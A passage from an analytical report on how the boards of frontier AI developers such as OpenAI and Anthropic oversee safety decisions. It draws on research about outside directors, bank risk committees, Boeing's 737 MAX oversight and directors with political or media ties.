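Some groups used a procedure meant to improve discussion, such as giving each member a candidate to represent or listing pros and cons. Three of these 21 groups chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups without a procedure. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to expect much from better meeting techniques.

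Real boards have some advantages over these groups. The Dutch board members had 15 minutes, couldn't consult their papers during the discussion and didn't know their colleagues had read different facts. An AI developer's directors can keep the safety report in front of them, and they know why a safety researcher is on the board. Her warning that a model could help someone build a weapon would also be harder to overlook than one more good point about a job candidate. But if she is the only one worried and the others have already made up their minds, the experiments suggest the decision will usually go against her.

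### Does a designated expert make other directors defer?

AI experts are still rare on boards, although The Conference Board found that 83% of S&P 500 boards had named AI a material risk, according to Business Chief (2026). This could be a reason for each board to appoint an expert.

Some lawyers and directors disagree. *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, April 2026), an article based on a law-firm memo, warns that other directors may defer too much to a designated AI expert. They would then challenge management less and might eventually stop learning about AI themselves. Suitable candidates are also scarce and may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies. Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn't Need An AI Specialist* adds that specialists can be too narrow and that well-informed generalists can challenge management effectively.

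Gesser and colleagues don't advise against appointing a suitable AI expert, but they think only a very small percentage of companies rely on AI so fundamentally that their boards need one. Frontier AI developers are surely among those companies.

Others argue that directors without expertise can't question management properly. Boardsi's *Most Boards Were Built for a Pre-AI World* argues that directors need experience to challenge assumptions, and that a series of briefings can't replace it. Boardsi recruits directors, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Cheemin Bo-Linn, a board chair and former technology executive, takes a middle position in Corporate Board Member's *Duty Of Care Now Requires AI Literacy, Says Veteran Director Cheemin Bo-Linn*. She thinks directors need basic knowledge of AI but don't have to be able to code.

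Deference is sometimes the better policy, though both sides tend to treat it as a bad thing. On the board with one expert who is right 80% of the time and six independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote gives the right answer 77% of the time, while always following the expert gives it 80% of the time. Deference becomes the worse policy only if the expert is right less than about 75% of the time. If the other six only repeat management's briefing, the board should follow her whenever she is more reliable than the briefing.

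How much a board loses by deferring to a safety researcher therefore depends on what its other directors know. Most directors of AI developers probably know little beyond what management tells them about whether a safety test would catch a dangerous ability, so the board loses almost nothing if they defer to her on that question. But a doctor who has overseen drug trials or a retired general may judge just as well as she does whether a known risk is worth taking. If they defer to her on that too, the board loses the benefit of their experience.

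Deferring to an expert is most dangerous when the board oversees that expert. At Anthropic, the board's safety expert is the chief executive, so outside directors who defer to the expert are deferring to the person they oversee. The two safety researchers on OpenAI's safety committee are outside directors. If they disagree with each other, the other three members have to weigh the arguments themselves.

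AI might also help directors. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expects it to narrow the gap between what executives and directors know by expanding what directors can analyse and question. It could help a banker find the weak points in a long safety report, but it couldn't find tests that staff had left out of the papers. A further difficulty at an AI developer is that directors might be using the company's own model to check whether the company's models are safe.

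## Do outside directors and risk experts improve decisions at other companies?

Outside directors help some companies and hurt others, depending largely on how easily they can learn about the business. Most research on risk is about banks. Banks with strong risk departments got through the 2008 financial crisis better than others, while those with more financial experts on their boards did worse. At Boeing, several directors knew the aviation industry well, but according to a stockholders' lawsuit, the board had no regular way of hearing about aircraft safety.

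### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies choose directors in response to their circumstances, so it is hard to tell what the directors themselves change. A company with low profits might appoint independent directors to reassure investors, and someone comparing it with other companies might then wrongly blame those directors for the low profits. Similarly, a cautious chief executive might appoint a safety researcher to the board and also delay risky products, and the researcher might wrongly get credit for the delays.

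*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) compared the profits and growth of 934 of the largest American companies between 1985 and 1995 with the make-up of their boards in early 1991. It measured independence as the percentage of independent directors minus the percentage of insiders, so a board of ten with seven independent directors and two insiders would score 50. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but the study found no evidence that this improved their performance. Companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest.

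Perhaps independent directors make no difference. Or perhaps they help, but weak companies appoint more of them, which hides the benefit. Or perhaps they help some companies and harm others, so the effects cancel out. To choose between these explanations, researchers need boards that changed for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. Directors' sudden deaths caused some such changes, and a 2002 change in American law caused many more.

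### What happens when a director dies suddenly

*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) examined how share prices at American companies responded to directors' sudden deaths from 1994 to 2007. A death from a heart attack or a plane crash is unrelated to how the company is doing, so the share price should fall on the news if investors thought the director was useful.

They had to be sure that investors hadn't expected the deaths. In a 2008 draft, the same pair, writing as Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, say they searched more than 5,000 newspaper articles and found 698 directors who had died. They excluded deaths from cancer or complications after surgery, and any case in which a report mentioned declining health.

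The final study covers 229 sudden deaths, including those of 108 independent directors. After an independent director died, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average. The companies were worth about $4 billion on average, so the loss was roughly $35 million each, according to HKUST Business School's *The Value of Independent Directors* (2011). Many shares move by more than 0.85% on an ordinary day, so the effect is visible only as an average over many deaths. In the 2008 draft, share prices showed no clear reaction to the deaths of insiders or of outside directors with ties to the company.

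The share price fell further if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote between insiders and outsiders. It fell 0.16 percentage points less for each year the director had served on the board, and 1.8 points less if the director had joined under the current chief executive. Investors seem to have placed more value on directors who were more independent of the chief executive.

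The price might fall because independent directors are more talented than insiders, rather than because they are independent. People who are independent on one board and insiders on another help to separate these explanations, since they bring the same skills to both. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders* reports that a comparison based on 30 such people put the value of independence at about 5% of the share price. The sample is small and the estimate is about six times the main one, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result still suggests that investors value independence itself.

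Investors may not value independence in every director. *Powerful Independent Directors* finds that a company's share price falls significantly after an independent director's death only if that director was well connected in business networks. It suggests that well-connected directors have better access to information and more credibility when they challenge managers. AI safety researchers may know few other directors, so they could lack these advantages on a board. But they often know the company's own researchers, and those contacts may be more useful for finding out about a faulty safety test.

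A larger weakness is that share prices reflect expected profits. If a director had been holding back profitable but dangerous products, the company's share price might well rise when she died.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, also find that it matters when a director joined. They call directors "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, whether or not the company counts them as independent. As the co-opted share of a board rises, the chief executive becomes less likely to lose the job over poor results and is paid more, without the pay becoming much more dependent on performance. The company also invests more.

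By this measure, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are co-opted. The exceptions are Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who joined the board in 2018, the year before Altman became chief executive. All four of Anthropic's outside directors are co-opted too, since Dario Amodei has run the company from the start. But the measure fits Anthropic badly, because it is meant to identify directors who feel they owe their seats to the chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently chose three of the four.

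### When the law forces companies to add outsiders

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and new stock-exchange rules soon required most of them to have a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied, but the rest had to change their boards whether they were doing well or badly, which helps researchers separate cause from effect.

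Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this difference in *When are outside directors effective?*. A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the upcoming rules. The share with a majority of independent directors rose from about 76% that year to 94% in 2005.

The three economists expected outsiders to be more useful at companies they could easily learn about. They judged a company easier to learn about if more stock analysts followed it and the analysts' earnings forecasts were closer together and more accurate. When few analysts follow a company and their forecasts are scattered and wrong, the insiders probably know a great deal that nobody else does.

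The table gives the draft's estimates of what happens when the proportion of outsiders rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between boards. Return on assets is a company's profit as a percentage of what it owns. Tobin's Q compares its market value with the value of its assets in the accounts.

| Type of company | Return on assets | Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for outsiders to learn about | 1.6 percentage points higher | 11% higher |
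| Hard for outsiders to learn about | 2.2 percentage points lower | 17.8% lower |

These effects are large. For a company with $10 billion of assets, 1.6 percentage points is $160 million a year. But the gains and losses roughly cancel out across all companies, which could explain why Bhagat and Black found no overall effect. The published study reaches the same conclusion as the draft. It adds that companies seem to understand the pattern, because those that are hard to learn about tend to choose fewer outsiders when they are free to.

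*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) points out that the law's new definition of independence let some companies comply by reclassifying directors they already had. A study that relied on the companies' own labels would count this as a real change in the board. Duchin and colleagues used a research firm's classification of each director, which should reduce the problem. The post still describes the evidence on the average effect of these rules as limited and contested.

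In simpler studies, the average relationship between board independence and company performance can reverse depending on the years studied. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013), which covered 1998 to 2007, found that companies with more independent boards had worse operating results before 2002 and better ones after.

How hard it is for outside directors to learn about a company can also change. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* studies the same legal change and finds that the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at companies that had to add independent directors. It concludes that companies can adjust how open they are to suit their directors' needs. These results suggest that a board of outsiders can push a company to explain itself better, even though Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief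 executive will tell a stricter board less.

### Are AI developers too hard for outsiders to understand?

AI developers look like the kind of company that outside directors harm. Much of the important information is secret, the technology changes within months, and a director can't learn much about an unreleased model from newspapers or competitors. Taken literally, the results of Duchin and colleagues would imply that AI developers should have more insiders on their boards.

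But their measure concerns earnings, and a company with predictable earnings can still have hidden dangers. Boeing was one of the most closely followed companies on the American stock market, so it would probably have counted as easy to learn about, yet that did not help its directors discover what was wrong with the 737 MAX. Anthropic's share listing will bring in analysts who forecast its revenue, but they can't tell a director whether a safety test would catch a dangerous ability.

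How much effort an outsider needs to become informed also depends on who the outsider is. Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could probably judge a technical evaluation in an afternoon, while a banker might need weeks and still be unsure. The study did not measure directors' expertise, so it can't show that specialists solve the problem, but its logic supports choosing outsiders who already know the field and giving them help, such as internal auditors who report to them.

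Directors also have limited time. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) studied boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards supervised better. They were more likely to replace a chief executive for poor results and paid less in excessive salaries, but they gave weaker strategic advice. Three members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also sit on both OpenAI boards, so they may face a similar trade-off between safety work and their other board duties.

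### Did strong risk departments protect banks?

Banks are probably the best-studied comparison for AI developers. Their products are hard for outsiders to understand, managers can profit from taking risks, and much of the damage from failures falls on other people. The 2008 crisis also quickly showed which banks had taken too much risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. The score reflected, among other things, how senior and well paid the chief risk officer was and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and did less trading in complex derivatives. They were also less exposed to large losses in 2007 and 2008.

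Strong risk officers might not be the reason a bank takes less risk, since a cautious bank might both hire them and avoid dangerous investments. To partly address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years from 2000 to 2008. Risk was lower when the bank's score was higher, even after they allowed for its size, profitability and chief executive's pay. The 2013 published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995–2010 and finds the same pattern for tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. The banks with stronger risk management also earned higher returns on their assets, so caution did not obviously cost them money.

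Comparing a bank with itself over time accounts for differences between banks that never change, such as a long tradition of prudence, but not for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. If a new chief executive decides to be more careful, the bank may strengthen its risk department and reduce its risks in the same few years.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used these requirements as a natural experiment and found little sign that either risk committees or chief risk officers made banks less risky.

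The two results are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful risk managers were, while the law mostly just required banks to have them. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because it has to can give the job to someone junior and ignore their advice. Most of the banks required to have a risk committee already had one, so the law may have mainly affected those that didn't want one.

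The limits a board sets for its risk managers to enforce may also matter. *Risk governance*, a 2018 study of American banks, found that banks performed better and had lower tail risk if they had adopted practices in which the board sets out how much risk the bank will accept. Here too, these banks may have become more careful in other ways at the same time. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is a safety framework that states in advance which dangerous abilities would stop a release.

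### Why financial experts went with more risk

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, whether measured from the banks' accounts or from market prices. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues report that the link between financial expertise and poor returns during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

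Minton and colleagues tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they proposed, and concluded that this did not explain the results. They think the experts supported more risk because, before the crisis, it looked good for stockholders.

Stockholders can gain from a gamble that loses money on average, because they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a bank has borrowed $95 million and can choose between safe loans and risky ones that are equally likely to do well or badly.

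| | Safe loans | Risky loans do well | Risky loans do badly | Average for risky loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bank's assets | $101m | $115m | $80m | $97.5m |
| Paid to depositors and other lenders | $95m | $95m | $80m | $87.5m |
| Left for stockholders | $6m | $20m | $0 | $10m |

The risky loans are worth $3.5 million less than the safe ones on average, but stockholders expect to gain $4 million from them. The bank's creditors lose $7.5 million on average, or the government does if it has insured the deposits. A director who knows little about finance might miss this opportunity, but an expert who serves the stockholders would see it and might recommend the risky loans.

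The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. If its model caused a catastrophe, the stockholders could lose the value of their shares, but any further harm would fall on others unless courts or insurers made somebody pay. A director who understood the technology and cared only about stockholders might accept more risk than one who didn't understand it. OpenAI Group's directors have a strong legal reason to avoid this, because they may consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Directors of other public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, have a weaker legal reason.

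Stockholders' interests may not fully explain why banks with more financial experts on their boards take more risk. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German regional cooperative banks, which belong to their members. Between 2004 and 2009, banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suggest that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. People who have succeeded by taking risks may trust themselves to judge new ones, regardless of who would gain.

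### Did independent boards do better in the crisis?

Independence and expertise seem to have opposite effects. Minton and colleagues studied American financial institutions from 2001 to 2008 and found that those with a higher percentage of independent directors had lower risk, as measured by market prices. But independence did not protect stockholders during the financial crisis.

*Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Companies whose boards were more independent had worse stock returns during the crisis. Erkens and colleagues suggest this was because these boards raised more money by selling new shares. Selling shares when prices are low leaves existing stockholders with a smaller part of the company, but the extra money makes it more likely that lenders will be repaid.

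Whether this was a bad decision depends on whose losses matter. It cost the stockholders money, but a bank with more capital is less likely to collapse and need a public bailout. Anyone judging the boards by share prices alone would rate them poorly for what may have been the responsible choice. Investors could judge an AI company's board just as harshly for delaying a dangerous model.

More independent boards were also more likely to replace the chief executive after large losses, according to an earlier draft of *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, based on 306 companies. Replacing the chief executive after a failure is useful at a bank that survives its losses, but would be less useful at an AI developer if the first serious failure did irreversible harm.

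### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pension funds from New York and Colorado later sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety.

Boeing's board included people who knew the industry. Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, was an aerospace engineer. Among the outside directors, David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral. Others came from drug companies, insurance, electricity and government.

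The lawsuit was about how the board used these people. According to the complaint, no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. The board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and did not require managers to report safety problems to it. Employees could report concerns only to managers. The directors first held a call about the Indonesian crash more than three weeks afterward, and attendance was optional. They accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe, and it kept flying until the second crash.

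In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, allowed the case against Boeing's directors to continue. She relied on the earlier ruling about Blue Bell, the ice cream maker, because safety is as essential to an aircraft company as clean food is to a food company. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no system of its own for monitoring safety. Federal inspections of Boeing's aircraft did not excuse the directors from setting one up. Zurn also found that the directors might have ignored a warning sign after the first crash.

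The directors settled that November for $237.5 million, so the claims never went to trial. A judge later approved the terms, according to Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The directors' insurers paid the whole sum to Boeing, minus fees and expenses, and the directors paid nothing, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021). The prospect of such a case therefore probably frightens a director less than the amount suggests, though bad publicity and years of litigation are still unpleasant.

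Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, to have at least three such directors in all, and to require an independent chair in its bylaws (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*). Few other large companies have made a binding promise about what their directors must know.

The settlement also created an ombudsman for employees who were afraid to report safety problems. The office would last at least five years and could also examine complaints about the program that lets Boeing employees do some of the regulators' checks. According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case, the ombudsman reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, so bad news still passes through an executive before it reaches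 the board.

Boeing had already made other changes. In 2019 the board created a permanent aerospace safety committee, removed Muilenburg as chairman and then dismissed him as chief executive. In 2021 it appointed David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aviation business, and Stayce Harris, a retired air force general and former airline pilot.

By January 2024 Boeing had a safety committee, more aviation experts on its board and a channel for complaints. That month a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that workers had left out the bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and blamed Boeing for not training and supervising its factory staff properly.

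One accident suggests that a better board takes a long time to affect what happens on a factory floor, if it does so at all. It doesn't prove that the changes failed, since nobody knows how many other accidents they prevented. The first crashes are stronger evidence. If the complaint was right, they show that a board can include people who know an industry well and still leave nobody responsible for asking about safety.

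### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about information costs probably applies to AI developers too, because directors at any company can't judge what they don't understand or haven't heard about. But the size of the effect doesn't transfer, because it comes from ordinary companies' profits and nobody has a similar measure of how well an AI developer avoids disasters.

The research on banks' risk departments also seems relevant to AI developers. A developer that gave a senior risk officer real authority would resemble the banks that did well in the financial crisis. A law that only required every developer to appoint a risk officer might achieve much less, judging by what happened to banks after Dodd-Frank.

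The results on financial experts are harder to apply to AI developers. The experts at the banks had mostly built careers in the business whose risks they were judging, which makes them more like people who have built or financed AI systems than like safety researchers, who specialize in finding dangers. The results therefore don't show that adding safety researchers will make a board more reckless. But directors who have built or financed AI systems may understand a model very well and be more confident about releasing it as a result, so a company that wants a more cautious board shouldn't treat every director with AI experience as a safety expert.

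Founder control also limits the comparison. At a typical listed company, the directors can dismiss the chief executive and investors can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's whole board, so even a very independent majority has less power there than it would at an ordinary bank.

Researchers can't easily fill these gaps by studying AI developers directly. Directors who know AI are rare, and directors who have studied its dangers are much rarer. Suppose six developers operate for five years, three of them with a safety researcher on the board, and that having one cuts a company's chance of a serious incident from 20% a year to 10%. On average, the three companies without a researcher would have three incidents in total, and the other three would have 1.5. Even with the risk halved, there would be about a 30% chance that the companies with a researcher had at least as many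 incidents as the others.

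## What do directors with communications and public-affairs experience add?

Directors who have worked in communications or public affairs can help a board predict how people will react to a decision, explain it to them, and persuade them to trust the company. Studies of other companies link such directors to higher share prices, faster sales growth and more favorable press coverage. None of these studies measures whether these directors improve decisions about safety. At Anthropic and Meta, people with good government contacts left the bodies that oversee management and soon joined management.

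### What such a director could do

Suppose a board wants to delay a model because tests suggest it could help someone make a biological weapon. The directors can't publish the tests, because they might help someone make one. The sales team has promised the model to customers, and employees own shares that may fall in value. Before the vote, a director who has run a company's public affairs would ask who needs to hear first, what the company can say without giving away the danger, and who will attack the decision and with what argument. The board might then warn its largest customers in advance, or choose a shorter delay that it can defend.

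Without this preparation, a board may soon have to reverse its decision, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 after dismissing Sam Altman with only a brief public explanation. The same skill can also help a board defend a bad decision, because someone who can persuade customers to accept a delay can probably persuade them that a rushed release is safe.

According to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology in 2026 after a dispute over military uses. The Trump administration later stopped the company for a time from selling its two best models to foreigners. Chris Liddell, who had worked in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, but this doesn't seem to have prevented the sales ban. He may still have helped the other directors anticipate the ban, or helped shorten it.

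A well-known name can also make outsiders trust a company. When Ben Bernanke joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called him "a heavyweight for a governance structure critics still question". Outsiders have little other information to judge by. Ellen Aprill, a law professor interviewed about OpenAI in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says it is very hard to know how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

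A famous director has a reputation to lose, and her resignation would embarrass the company, which gives outsiders some reason to trust her. But she can resign in protest only over things she has heard about, and her colleagues may defer to her on subjects she doesn't know. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles that serve mainly as public relations, and a company could use a distinguished board in the same way.

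Anthropic's new safety committee may run this risk. The company's October 2026 filing disclosed a safety and risk committee on its board, according to the Reuters report on KSL, so OpenAI is no longer the only developer with one. The committee's two members were Liddell and Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, neither of whom has worked in AI safety.

### Do political connections pay?

Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, studied the political ties of directors at S&P 500 companies. When a company announced that it was nominating someone with such ties, its share price tended to rise more than market movements could explain. After the Republicans won the presidency in 2000, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it.

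The election is the better test because a company doesn't control who wins the presidency, while a director's nomination may coincide with other good news about the company. The result also suggests that a connection to one party can suddenly become a handicap.

Political connections are worth less in some places than in others. Janssen (2014), in *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?*, repeated the test in Germany, where Angela Merkel replaced Gerhard Schröder as chancellor after the 2005 election, and found that connections made little difference to share prices.

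Companies can also buy influence through political campaigning. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed them to spend their own money on independent campaigns. Albuquerque, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Citizens United vs. FEC and Corporate Political Activism*, found that politically connected companies had lower stock returns than others when the ruling came out. They estimate that the ruling cut the value of a political connection by $6.9 million, presumably because any company could now pay for some of what a connected director had offered.

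In China, politically connected directors seem to have cost stockholders money. *Politically connected boards, value or cost* reports that when regulators banned government officials from the boards of listed companies, shares in the affected companies rose on average. This suggests that investors thought the companies were better off without the officials. The paper argues that these directors hurt stockholders more by pursuing other interests than they helped them through their contacts.

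As in the research on directors' sudden deaths, share prices here reflect only expected profits. A director who talked a government out of a sensible safety rule could raise them as much as one who helped the company obey the rule cheaply.

### Marketers and media professionals

Whitler, Krause and Lehmann (2018), in *When and How Board Members with Marketing Experience Facilitate Firm Growth*, searched 64,086 biographies of directors at S&P 1500 companies for marketing experience, and used company data from 2007 to 2012. According to the American Marketing Association, revenue growth was 5.78 percentage points higher at companies with at least one experienced marketer on the board.

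That is a lot to credit to one director, and companies that already plan to expand may be more likely to recruit a marketer. Whitler and colleagues found that the link was stronger when a company had a weak market share and its industry was growing slowly. AI is growing fast, so a marketer would probably add less at an AI company.

The study is only loosely about communication. Aspara and Korkiakoski point out that its "marketing experience" mainly means understanding customers and has little to do with advertising or public relations. According to the webinar page for the American Marketing Association's *When and How Board Members with Marketing Experience Facilitate Firm Growth*, marketers on a board also need a strong champion, such as a chief executive who also chairs it. That arrangement may help sales, but it would be a poor fit for a board that is supposed to restrain the chief executive.

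Research on directors with media experience is more directly relevant. In *Benefits of Publicity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), the accounting professor Umit Gurun summarises a study of directors who had been owners, executives, board members, editors or journalists at news organisations. The study covers articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and eight local newspapers from 1996 to 2006. Companies with such a director had 33% more articles written about them in a year, with 20% fewer negative words in those articles.

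Gurun concludes that these directors bring expertise rather than favors from old colleagues. They may, for instance, help the company hire better public-relations firms. The *Journal* and the *Times* did not give especially favorable coverage to companies whose directors had direct ties to those newspapers, as they should have if the directors were relying on favors.

The extra coverage was greatest when a company's industry had many violations of product or employee safety rules. Companies with media professionals also did more socially responsible work after a bad event. They may have been making amends or seeking favorable coverage, and Gurun's results are compatible with either. The difference matters for an AI developer because lenient coverage of a safety failure would give governments and the public less warning of the next one.

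Di Giuli and Laux, in *The Effect of Media-Linked Directors on Financing and External Governance*, studied American companies that shared a director with a media company between 2002 and 2019. These companies got more media coverage. They also took out less bank debt and issued more bonds, with each change equal to about 5% of their assets. Banks watch their borrowers closely, while bondholders are numerous and each tends to leave the watching to the others. Di Giuli and Laux think lenders see press attention as a substitute for a bank's supervision.

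They also found that directors had this effect only if they currently held a seat at a media company, not if they had worked in the media in the past. This suggests that access matters rather than skill, the opposite of Gurun's conclusion. Both could be right, since one study measures financing and the other measures coverage. But that would mean banks supervise these companies less because the press is watching them, even though the press covers them more favorably than other companies.

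### Cuéllar's move from the Trust to Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee of the LTBT in January 2026. In Anthropic's announcement (2026), the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, said it needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and planned to return to Stanford University in July to run a research center and a scholarship program. About a month after he began leading the center, he gave up both Stanford posts to join Anthropic, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

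Anthropic announced on 4 August that Cuéllar would be its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. He reports to Daniela Amodei, a spokesperson told Dastin. Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, which also oversees her. As a trustee, Cuéllar had helped to oversee that board, and he was in office when the Trust appointed Narasimhan to it.

Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee or had the job in mind. The worry is about the remaining trustees' incentives. Anthropic says it pays its trustees only for their time and service. But the prospect of a senior job is also a financial interest, and a trustee can't disclose an offer that nobody has made yet. Nasdaq's limit on payments to independent directors has the same gap, because it covers the past three years but not what a director might earn next.

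Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve Anthropic's mission or make the trustees less independent. The trustees also consult the company before electing a new member.

There is a good case for the move, though. Trustees work part-time and can't make policy, whereas Cuéllar can now shape, day to day, what Anthropic asks of governments. He co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires large developers to report safety incidents. If he still believes in such rules, the public may gain more from his new job than it lost when he left the Trust. He also resigned as a trustee rather than hold both roles. Anthropic badly needed someone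 who could talk to an administration that had blacklisted it, and Oren Cass, a conservative policy expert and friend of Cuéllar's, expected him to be "open-minded" about the administration's positions.

Cuéllar had been chosen as a trustee for his knowledge of law and geopolitics, and his departure left the Trust with only three trustees for the eleven weeks until Chris Stubbs joined. Stubbs filled a different vacancy, as Kahn reports, so Cuéllar's seat stayed empty.

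### Powell McCormick's move from Meta's board to its management

Dina Powell McCormick spent 16 years at Goldman Sachs and served in two Republican administrations. She joined Meta's board in April 2025 and left it on 19 December. Bloomberg's *Meta Board Member Powell McCormick Resigns After Eight Months* (2025) reported that day that she was considering an advisory role with Meta's senior leaders, so she had evidently thought about working with them while she was still overseeing them.

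On 12 January, Meta made Dina Powell McCormick president and vice chairman. The new position focused on working with governments and investors to build and pay for AI infrastructure. Meta (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg praising her experience of global finance and her "deep relationships around the world". Fortune (2026) says more bluntly that Meta needed an advocate in Washington who could get through to the administration. Trump publicly congratulated her within minutes of the announcement. AP's *Meta names former Trump adviser Dina Powell McCormick as president* (2026) describes the appointment as part of a wider effort by Meta to improve its ties with Trump.

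This move probably weakened independent oversight less than Cuéllar's did, because Zuckerberg already had enough votes to choose every director. The argument for it is similar to the argument for Cuéllar's. Meta expected to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026, largely on AI, and finding partners for that spending is a full-time job. Outsiders can more easily judge an executive who does this work openly than an outside director who does it quietly.

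Still, two such moves within eight months suggest that public-affairs expertise is hard to keep on an oversight body. A safety researcher who moves into management mostly keeps looking for dangers, whereas someone with good political contacts becomes the company's advocate, and companies will pay a lot for a good one. A one-year waiting period between overseeing a company and working for it would reduce the temptation to please management in the hope of a job, but it would also deter some good mid-career candidates.

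### How Google's advisory council collapsed

Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, announced the company's eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, and Google closed it a week later. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Walker planned four meetings that year on questions such as face recognition. The members would write reports but could not veto a project, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019).

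Two of the council's members were controversial from the start. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google's staff had recently protested against Google's work analysing drone footage for the US Air Force. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant in an open letter, and accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of the people affected. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

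Critics blamed how Google picked the members. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the philosopher Patrick Lin says the council looked like a list of "some important people we know", with only one philosopher on it. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics program, faults Google for not explaining its criteria.

Bryson (2019), a member of the council, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* being told that Google wanted people who knew things its own staff didn't, and who would criticise it forcefully but also listen. Most of the eight members were academics in relevant fields. Public standing was at most one of several reasons for choosing them, so the council is imperfect evidence against choosing people for their standing.

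It is better evidence of how fragile such a body can be. The council had no powers and no record, so people could judge it only by its members, and one unpopular member was enough to end it. The other members' expertise was wasted. They were due to spend a whole day looking for faults in Google's draft policy on face recognition, a technology that Bryson says deeply worried the Google staff she had spoken to.

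The collapse also suggests that public-affairs experts don't reliably predict how people will react. Walker had as much public-affairs experience as almost anyone in the industry, and he misjudged his own colleagues.

### Board, management or outside advisers?

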